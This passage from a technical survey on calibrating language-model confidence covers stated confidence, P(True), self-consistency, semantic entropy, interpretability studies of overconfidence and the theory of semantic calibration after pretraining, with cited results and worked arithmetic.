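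The design of the tests makes that explanation more likely. Li and colleagues discarded some answers so that exactly half of the rest were right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. It is perfectly calibrated on the original questions, but on a balanced set its accuracy is 50% and its ECE is 0.4. Balancing therefore favours any method that produces confidences near one half, and the ECEs in the table do not show how well calibrated the models would be in use. Balancing may also explain some of the strong correlation (0.76) that Li and colleagues found between a model's accuracy and its ECE under UQAC. AUROC does not depend on the proportion of right answers, and sampling had a clearly better AUROC.

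The seven versions in step 4 also don't represent the full range of chains that the sum is supposed to cover. In the arithmetic example, the chain that ends in 15 probably takes a different approach from the one that ends in 12, perhaps from the first line. Changing one token in the chain that ends in 12 and keeping the rest will rarely produce it. UQAC can detect uncertainty at particular points in the chain the model generated, but most of the probability of 15 comes from a chain it never examines. It also needs the model's attention weights, which companies that offer their models only through an online service do not normally provide. It is faster than sampling five chains, however, because it needs only one full response.

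## Asking a model to state its confidence

Verbalised confidence is a number or phrase that a model writes when a prompt asks how confident it is. The method needs no access to logits, so it works with any chat service. The stated confidence applies to the meaning of the answer, so it should not depend on the wording. It could also avoid the problem with token probabilities after a chain of thought, because a model that states its confidence at the end can draw on the whole chain, including any signs of doubt. In practice, the numbers are usually too high and often separate right answers from wrong ones poorly.

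### Ways of asking

The most direct method is to ask the model for an answer and a percentage confidence in the same response. The user can also ask for the answer first and the percentage in a second message. For multiple-choice questions, the user can ask for a probability for every option and take the chosen option's probability as the confidence.

Another format is a verbal scale, where the model picks a phrase such as "almost certain" or "likely" and the researcher converts it to a number. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried two conversions. One used a survey in which 123 people gave a probability for each phrase. The other assigned each phrase the model's accuracy on the calibration questions where it had chosen that phrase, which is a form of post-hoc rescaling.

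A prompt can also ask for several guesses with a probability for each. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give Canberra 70%, Sydney 25% and Melbourne 5%, so its answer is Canberra with a confidence of 0.7. The idea comes from the psychological finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives to their first answer. Asking for alternatives should also help because the probabilities of competing answers cannot add up to more than 1.

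The last common format is a separate question about whether a proposed answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model the question and one of its own answers, followed by the options "True" and "False". They used the probability that the model gave to "True", which they call P(True), as its confidence. This is a token probability, but it reflects a judgement about the answer rather than the likelihood of the answer's wording. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked for a written percentage instead, in a new conversation. They reasoned that people often find mistakes more easily in someone else's work than in their own.

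### The first studies, 2022 to 2023

These formats date from when models were much weaker, and the figures here are mainly of historical interest. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, showed that a model could learn to state a useful confidence. They gave GPT-3 about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, measured its accuracy on each kind, trained it to state that accuracy as its confidence, and then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the best constant from the training problems (0.341) and the answer's token probability (0.374). On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than the constant (0.153) and worse than the token probability (0.104). Transfer to new material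 is still a weakness of such training. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, found that away from the training questions, trained confidence follows the consistency of a model's answers rather than their accuracy.

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to stay near 0.5. With 20 examples it was much better calibrated, although the examples improved the scale of the scores more than they improved AUROC. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped further, especially when the answers were short. A model probably has trouble judging its own answers because it generates the ones it already gives a high probability. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at telling right answers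 from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

They also trained an extra output to predict, before the model answered, whether its answer would be correct. Trained only on trivia questions, this output had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.624 on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems and 0.606 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

Tian and colleagues compared the formats on post-trained chat models. The table gives GPT-3.5's ECE on trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

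| Source of the confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One percentage, stated with the answer | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrase, converted with the survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, converted with measured accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

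The paper's best-known conclusion is that stated confidence is better calibrated than these models' own probabilities, often with half the ECE. But most of the companies did not provide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from agreement among ten sampled answers. The improvement was also mostly in the scale of the confidence scores, not in how well they ranked the answers. On SciQ, asking for four guesses cut ECE by three quarters, while the measure of ranking rose only from 0.752 to 0.763. Claude 1's stated percentages, however, had a higher ECE than its sampled answers on two of the three question sets.

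Xiong and colleagues got less encouraging results when they asked five models to give their confidence as a percentage on eight question sets, which included arithmetic, law and common sense. The average ECE ranged from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4, and the average AUROC from 0.513 to 0.627. Most of the stated percentages were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. When GPT-4 wrote a chain of thought on GSM8K, it was right 93.6% of the time and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence could not be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

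No prompt was best in every case. Asking for confidence in a new conversation gave GPT-4 the most consistent improvement, while asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5. Agreement among several sampled answers usually ranked GPT-3.5's answers better than a single stated number did. These results are compatible with those of Tian and colleagues, because a method can halve a very large calibration error and still leave a large one.

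### Eleven models on six question sets

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison of 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. It classes five as reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4) and six as chat models. For most questions, the prompt asked for brief reasoning, an answer and a probability between 0 and 1. For the HaluEval question set, it asked only for the probability that a supplied answer was correct, and about half of those answers were false.

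Stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The table shows averages over the 11 models for each question set.

| Question set | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 96% | 91% | 0.07 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | 0.15 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 82% | 92% | 0.11 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | 0.30 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 53% | 61% | 0.10 |
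| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52% | 69% | 0.18 |

If every question set counts equally, the averages are 80% and 73%, so the overall figures depend on the mix of questions. The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and overconfident on the other four. Psychologists have long known of this "hard-easy effect" in people. It can arise simply because confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, which makes it too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. For example, someone who always said 85% would be overconfident on sets where they got less than 85% right and underconfident on sets where they got more than 85% right.

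The averages also hide large differences between models. On the logic puzzles, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and both Gemini models were right at least 95% of the time, and their ECE was between 0.01 and 0.15. The other seven were right 29% to 45% of the time but stated average confidences of 64% to 90%, with an ECE of at least 0.32. These figures cover only 86 of the 230 puzzles, because the researchers removed any puzzle for which at least one model's output was unusable. Reasoning models are not always well calibrated. On HaluEval, o3 had an ECE of 0.02, but Claude Sonnet 4 stated an average confidence of 96% even though nearly half of its answers were false.

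Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the kind of question. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables provide the actual probability. For a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average when the actual figure was 9.6%. For 20 years, they stated 80.5% when the actual figure was 92.0%.

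The reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than the chat models did. The actual probability of being right is known only for LifeEval, where its correlation with stated confidence averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. Michael and colleagues also fitted a line relating overconfidence to difficulty. The slope is near 0 if a model's confidence falls as much as its accuracy on harder questions, and near 1 if its confidence hardly changes. The slope averaged 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models, and was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3.

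Some of this advantage probably comes from memory, because the life tables are public. An automated check found that about 71% of the LifeEval responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used specific table values, as did 50% of those from o3 but less than 1% of those from the two Claude Sonnet models. Among responses with no sign of the tables, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had a low ECE of 0.037. Claude Sonnet 4's was 0.071, only slightly better than the chat model GPT-4o's 0.084.

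On LifeEval, an average of 61.1% of the reasoning models' confidences were multiples of 5%, compared with 91.4% of the chat models'. Among the reasoning models, the share ranged from 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4. On HaluEval, however, four of the five reasoning models gave multiples of 5% more than 99% of the time. Rounding by itself does little harm to calibration, since moving a probability to the nearest 5% changes it by at most 2.5 percentage points. It harms discrimination more, when a model gives many different answers the same number.

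Michael and colleagues could compare stated confidence with the token probability of the answer for GPT-4o and the two Llama models in their study. Stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated. The token probabilities tended to be higher, and the researchers note that the model's reasoning distorts them when it already names the chosen option.

### Where the number comes from

When a model writes "90%", it generates the number the same way as any other text. Nothing in this process ties the number to the answer's token probability or to the model's accuracy. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models may be imitating the way people talk about confidence, which would explain why the numbers tend to be round and high. Training on human ratings may also raise stated confidence if people prefer answers that sound sure.

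The confidence a model states is not arbitrary, however. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model computes its confidence while answering or only when a prompt requests it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarizes the result as follows: the model computes a confidence while answering, stores it in its activations next to the answer, and retrieves it later. The stored activations explained differences in stated confidence that token probabilities did not. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also reports that small classifiers trained on internal activations can reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence is close to chance. The activations therefore contain some information about correctness that the stated confidence does not reflect.

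Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a network that raise a model's stated confidence. They tested two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on three sets of factual questions. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the prompt with the correct one and left the rest unchanged. They measured the effect using the difference between the logits for high ratings, such as 85 and 99, and low ones, such as 10 and 25. Surprisingly, the correct answer sometimes made the model much less confident. The researchers used those cases to trace the components that had produced the original high rating.

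Most of the effect came from a few attention heads and feed-forward blocks (the parts of each layer that process one position at a time), mainly in the middle and late layers. Removing 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high ratings. The researchers then used a technique called steering to weaken the ten most important components while the model gave its rating. They subtracted part of the average difference in activity between the original and altered prompts.

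| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE with the best steering strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 |

On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering reduced ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. Effects this large are good evidence that the components cause much of the overconfidence in these models. Steering is less impressive as a practical correction, because Platt scaling of the stated numbers, fitted on half of the questions, had a lower ECE in all four cases that Zhao and colleagues compared. For Llama on PopQA, the steering strength with the lowest ECE had a worse Brier score than a slightly milder one (0.161 against 0.146), so the stronger steering probably removed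 some useful information along with the bias.

The researchers also tested what these components respond to by replacing the model's answers. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen2.5-3B had answered "architect". They replaced this with the correct answer, "politician", a plausible wrong one, "priest", or an unrelated one, "board game". Over many such questions, the preference for high ratings fell by 8.5 units with correct answers, 7.7 with plausible wrong ones and 8.7 with unrelated ones. The components therefore seem to raise confidence in whatever the model answered, whether or not it is right. But the test used one model and one question set, and included only cases in which the correct answer had lowered confidence. In other cases the correct answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different. The study has therefore found one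 source of overconfidence but has not explained everything that determines the model's stated confidence.

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found that the form of the answer greatly affects how often a model is overconfident. They gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which, for instance, a pencil is in one of three boxes and the text rules out either one box or two. If it rules out only one, the model should express uncertainty. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of such cases when it completed a sentence in words and in 27% when it could reply "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80% of them, even though any lower number would have counted as uncertain.

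They also identified features (recurring patterns in the model's internal activity) that contribute to certain or uncertain wording. Certainty appeared to be the default, with a small group of features overriding it when the story left room for doubt. Suppressing the 20 strongest uncertainty features reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%, while suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features had no effect on certain answers. Amplifying the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 errors in words and 30 of 82 failures to abstain, but only 1 of 241 errors in numbers. In those numerical errors, the model already gave the token "5" an average probability of 0.95, and amplifying the features hardly changed it.

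A model that writes "might" in the right places can therefore still state a useless confidence score. However, both sets of experiments used small models that answered without a long chain of reasoning, and larger reasoning models may produce their scores differently.

### Hard questions and guessing

Developers seldom publish calibration figures, so the main public ones come from an outside test, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Scale Labs maintains a leaderboard for the test and calculates a calibration error from each model's stated confidence. This root-mean-square error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin before averaging, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

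The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the company's results of 18 February 2026. The last column in the table below is simple arithmetic and gives the error each model would have had if it had stated 100% confidence in every answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
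| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

All five were badly overconfident. Gemini was the most accurate, but its calibration error was almost as large as if it had claimed certainty on every answer. Claude and GPT-5 Pro moderated their confidence more. Models are probably less overconfident in ordinary use than on this exam, because the hard-easy effect is strongest on hard questions like these. Errors in the answer key would also make models look more overconfident than they are. A 2025 investigation suggested that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

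Newer models are much more accurate. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists 55.5% for Claude Fable 5. A model with that accuracy could state 100% confidence in every answer and have a calibration error of 44.5, lower than any in the table. Calibration error can therefore fall solely because a model's answers improve, even if the model gets no better at judging which ones are right.

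Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, also measures how often models guess. Its test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, lets a model decline to answer. The firm takes the questions that a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a share of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

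The firm calls this share the "hallucination rate", but it does not measure calibration. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions in a test, stating a confidence of 0.3 each time, and gets 30 right. Its rate is 100% because it never declined to answer, yet it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a second model answers only 40 of the questions, stating 0.99 each time, and also gets 30 right. It is better at declining to answer, so its rate is only 14% (10 wrong answers out of the 70 questions it did not get right), but its stated confidence is far less trustworthy, with an ECE of 0.24.

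## Measuring agreement among sampled answers

A user can estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. This works with any chat service and doesn't rely on the model's judgement of its own work. It also suits reasoning models, because each sample comes with a new chain of reasoning. Its main weakness is that a model can make the same mistake every time.

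### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed the method as a way to make models more accurate:

1. Sample K chains for the same question, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each chain and ignore the rest.
3. Return the most common answer.

Self-consistency is the share of the K answers that match the most common one, and it serves as the confidence. If six of ten reasoning chains for an arithmetic problem end in 12, three in 15 and one in 18, the method returns 12 with a confidence of 0.6.

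Wang and colleagues expected correct chains of reasoning to agree with each other more often than incorrect ones. Taking the most common answer from 40 samples raised the accuracy of PaLM, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. They also found that accuracy on these problems was higher when more samples agreed, and suggested using agreement as a measure of uncertainty.

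Giving more weight to more confident responses does not appear to make voting more accurate. When Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the response's length-adjusted probability, accuracy was 74.1%, no better than with a plain vote, because the probabilities were nearly equal. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven kinds of weighting with eight newer models on five sets of questions. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote, and weighting changed the chosen answer in only 1.5% of cases.

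### Semantic entropy

Counting matches is easy when the answers are numbers or letters, but free text can express one answer in many ways. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group the sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a smaller language model makes that judgement. The semantic entropy is then

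entropy = −Σ p log(p),

where p is the probability of each group and the sum runs over the groups. In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if the three strings count as different answers and 0.33 if the first two count as one.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that needs no token probabilities and uses each group's share of the samples as p. For ten answers split 6, 3 and 1, the entropy is

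−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90.

The entropy of ten sampled answers is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. Unlike self-consistency, entropy depends on how the minority answers are distributed. A split of 6 and 4 has an entropy of 0.67 and a split of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has 1.23, but self-consistency is 0.6 in both cases. Entropy is not a confidence, because it can exceed 1, higher values mean less certainty, and it describes the whole set of answers instead of any one of them. A developer who wants a probability has to fit a rescaling function on labelled examples.

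Farquhar and colleagues tested the method with ten samples per question on trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions and arithmetic. The average AUROC over 30 combinations of model and question set was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning and 0.698 for P(True). These were older models that answered in a single sentence. The grouping can fail. A model asked for the launch date of a television service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

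The method is meant to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. They state that it does not address systematic errors of reasoning.

### Why sampling suits reasoning

Sampling whole chains estimates the model's overall probability for an answer, which the token probabilities after a single chain do not show. The model produces each chain in proportion to its probability, so the share of samples ending in a given answer approaches that answer's overall probability as the number of samples, K, grows. If the chains that lead to 12 have a total probability of 0.6, about six samples in ten will end in 12. Whether 0.6 is also the chance that 12 is correct depends on how the model was trained.

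*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared calibration with and without reasoning in 16 combinations of model and question set, using models that take both images and text. With reasoning, the expected calibration error (ECE) of agreement among sampled answers fell in all 16 combinations, while the ECE of the sequence probability rose in most of them. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, on visual mathematics problems, reasoning lowered the ECE of agreement from 0.521 to 0.268 and raised that of the sequence probability from 0.397 to 0.513. An ECE of 0.268 is still large, so agreement remained poorly calibrated in this case.

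### Errors that most chains share

Agreement measures how stable an answer is, and a stable answer can be wrong. Suppose the right answer in the ten-sample example is 15. Drawing a thousand more samples would show more precisely how often the model answers 12, but the confidence would stay near 0.6 and the answer would still be wrong. Voting lowers accuracy in such cases, because a single sample is right 30% of the time and a large vote almost never is. This is common on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Althoubi, 2026) found that, for two small models, voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the problems in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

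Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that agreement can be badly calibrated. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which are not reasoning models. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.41. GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate, but its samples agreed less, and its ECE was 0.30. Prompting GPT-4.1 mini to write a chain of thought lowered its ECE to 0.22.

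Ding shuffled the answer options and found that part of the agreement on these questions came from a preference for certain positions in the list. A model that tends to pick the second option when it is unsure will look consistent as long as the options stay in the same order.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that a model repeats in all 15 sampled answers to a question. The researchers tested nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on school science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Repeated errors may therefore make up a growing proportion of mistakes as models improve.

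They also tested error detection on four models, two from the Qwen family, one Llama and one Mistral. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were repeated. The low figures follow almost from the definition, since a correct answer can't have more agreement than a wrong answer that is repeated every time. The results for P(True) are more informative because it does not measure agreement. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75, so repeated errors are harder to tell from correct answers by that measure too.

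Long reasoning seems to make the remaining wrong answers more likely to match. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models with and without a long chain of reasoning, so each model's weights were the same in both conditions. He drew eight samples per problem and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem match. In the ten-sample example, if 12 is correct, the wrong answers are 15, 15, 15 and 18. Three of the six pairs match, so the probability is 0.5.

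This probability rose with reasoning switched on in all ten comparisons (two models on five question sets), by a median of 0.133. For the larger model on 500 competition mathematics problems, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487. To test whether the increase arose because reasoning solved the easier problems and left a different set of errors, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors in both modes, and the median increase was still 0.124.

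Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct, from 0.369 to 0.136. Users therefore encounter fewer errors, but agreement is slightly worse at detecting them. On the competition problems, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the smaller model and from 0.956 to 0.939 for the larger one. This decline did not appear on every question set, and the comparison covers only one family of models.

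A second model can catch some shared errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same error in every sample. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) found that when a model's sampled answers agree, other models disagree with them more if they are wrong. Adding this disagreement to the model's own inconsistency improved the ranking of answers for five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. But models from different developers do not err independently. Ding found that the smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

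### Few samples and long chains

Self-consistency is a coarse measure when K is small. With two samples, it can only be 0.5 or 1. With ten samples, an answer that the model gives with probability 0.6 will often get five or seven votes, because the standard deviation of its share is about 0.15.

Self-consistency is also biased upwards, because it reports the share of whichever answer was most common in the sample. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, the average self-consistency is 0.76 with two samples and 0.65 with ten. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) avoids this bias by choosing one response first and then counting how many of the others agree with it.

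Small samples also make semantic entropy too low because they miss rare answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the problem ecologists face in estimating how many species a survey missed. If many groups contain only one answer, the sample probably missed other groups. The paper builds on a standard correction from ecology, which raises the entropy of the 6, 3 and 1 split from 0.90 to 1.06. For all five models and four question sets tested, the paper's own version was closer than the uncorrected entropy to an estimate based on 100 samples.

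More samples would solve both problems, but each one requires another full chain, which can be tens of thousands of tokens long. Zollo and colleagues move most of this computation to a calibration stage that does not require knowing the correct answers. A developer samples two responses to each of several hundred questions and records whether the two responses agree. The developer then uses isotonic regression to predict agreement from a score of the first response, such as its token probability. For a new question, the model writes one response, and the fitted function converts that response's score into a confidence.

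Whether two responses agree on one question is weak evidence, but the agreement rate across many questions with similar scores is informative. If 200 first responses have scores near 0.9 and the second response agrees in 140 cases, the confidence for that score is 0.70. Zollo and colleagues report that the method substantially improved calibration across nine open-weight reasoning models and five sets of mathematics and factual questions.

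The gap between confidence and accuracy is at most the error in predicting agreement plus the difference between agreement and accuracy. More unlabelled questions reduce the prediction error but not the difference between agreement and accuracy, which widens when sampled answers share the same mistake.

### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Agreement and stated confidence can fail on different questions, so combining them may work better than using either alone. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They used three open-weight reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) and 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in science and related subjects, and six in a group labelled humanities, which included law and business. They generated ten responses to each question, each with a stated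 confidence, and repeatedly drew up to eight of them at random to simulate smaller samples.

They compared three scores for the most common answer. One was self-consistency. Another was the average confidence stated in the responses that gave that answer. The third was an equal mix:

mix = 0.5 × self-consistency + 0.5 × average stated confidence.

The table shows the AUROC of each score, averaged over the models and tasks.

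| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Equal mix | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Equal mix | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In all three groups, the mix with two samples ranked answers better than either of the other scores did with eight. Using the mix with two samples instead of one stated confidence improved ranking by 0.129 in mathematics and 0.064 in each of the other groups. Six more samples added another 0.042 in mathematics and about 0.02 elsewhere. A developer with a limited budget therefore benefits most from the second sample.

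The mix probably works so well with two samples because each score breaks the other's ties. Suppose a model states 90% in both responses. The mix is 0.95 if the answers agree and 0.70 if they differ. Differences in stated confidence usually change the mix by less than this 0.25, since models tend to state a narrow range of high numbers. The mix therefore ranks answers mainly by whether the two samples agree, and then by stated confidence. This would also explain why Del and colleagues found that almost any mix of the two scores did about equally well. They also found that the two scores ranked answers least alike with few samples and in mathematics, which is where combining them helped most.

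The mathematics average is less certain than it looks because one of its three tasks has only 60 problems, taken from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With a single sample, gpt-oss-20b solved about 96% of them, so its AUROC on that task depends on two or three errors. On the two larger mathematics tasks alone, the average AUROC is 0.816 for the mix with two samples and 0.812 for stated confidence with eight. The mix still matches the ranking quality of eight stated confidences with a quarter of the samples, but most of its lead over them disappears.

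Stated confidence was usually better than self-consistency, with AIME and law as the main exceptions. In law, self-consistency with eight samples had an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence. Del and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b with short and long reasoning at matched token budgets. Self-consistency was much weaker with long reasoning in mathematics, physics and psychology, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes errors more alike.

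These results all concern ranking. Del and colleagues chose AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and the possible self-consistency values depend on the number of samples. They did not measure calibration, so a mix of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance of being right. With two samples, a model that never states less than 80% cannot have a mix below 0.65, even on questions it nearly always gets wrong. To use the mix as a probability, a developer would have to rescale it on labelled questions, separately for each number of samples.

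## Why pretraining calibrates short answers but not reasoned ones

Agreement among sampled answers usually has to be rescaled before it can serve as a probability, but not when a base model answers briefly. In that case, the share of samples that give the most common answer is close to the chance that this answer is right, although nobody trained the model to report confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation, which also implies that this calibration can fail when a model reasons before it answers.

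Researchers already knew that base models' next-token probabilities are often calibrated. For example, pre-trained GPT-4's probabilities for the answer letters in multiple-choice questions were calibrated. Training adjusts next-token probabilities directly, but it never groups responses that mean the same thing, so calibration at the level of meaning is more surprising.

### Semantic confidence

Suppose a base model, asked for the capital of Australia, writes "Canberra" with probability 0.42, "It's Canberra" with 0.28, "Sydney" with 0.18 and "It's Sydney" with 0.12. Grouping these answers by meaning gives Canberra a probability of 0.70 and Sydney 0.30. Nakkiran and colleagues define semantic confidence as the probability of the most likely group, here 0.70. A model is semantically calibrated if its semantic confidence matches how often its most likely answer is right, so that answers given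 with confidence 0.7 are right 70% of the time.

Self-consistency estimates the same quantity if the samples are drawn at temperature 1. A lower temperature would inflate the share of the most likely answer.

### How miscalibration raises the training loss

Base models learn by minimizing cross-entropy, which is the negative log-likelihood of the training text. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7 on many questions, but its top answer is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every response that gives the top answer by a number w below 1, then rescaling all the probabilities so they add up to 1.

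With w = 9/14, or about 0.64, the top answer's probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6, while "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" keep the same ratio to each other. Where the top answer is right, the loss rises by log(0.7/0.6), or 0.154. Where it is wrong, the loss falls by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.288. The average change is

0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023,

so the model improves. If its top answer had been right 70% of the time, any such reweighting would have raised the average loss.

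Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly semantically calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no reweighting of this kind lowers its loss on them, where w can differ for each level of semantic confidence. The theorem applies to any way of grouping responses, including ways unrelated to meaning.

The theorem also has a version for imperfect calibration. With cross-entropy, it implies that if a model's ECE is ε, some reweighting would lower its loss by at least 2ε². For an ECE of 0.1, that is 0.02, close to the 0.023 in the example. For an ECE of 0.02, the guaranteed gain is only 0.0008, so training may do little to remove such small errors. The theory therefore predicts good but not perfect calibration.

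### What the model has to predict

A language model cannot reweight whole responses directly, because it produces them one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the same reweighting can be done token by token:

new P(token) ∝ old P(token) × [1 + (w − 1)g],

where g is the probability that the response will end up giving the top answer if it continues with that token.

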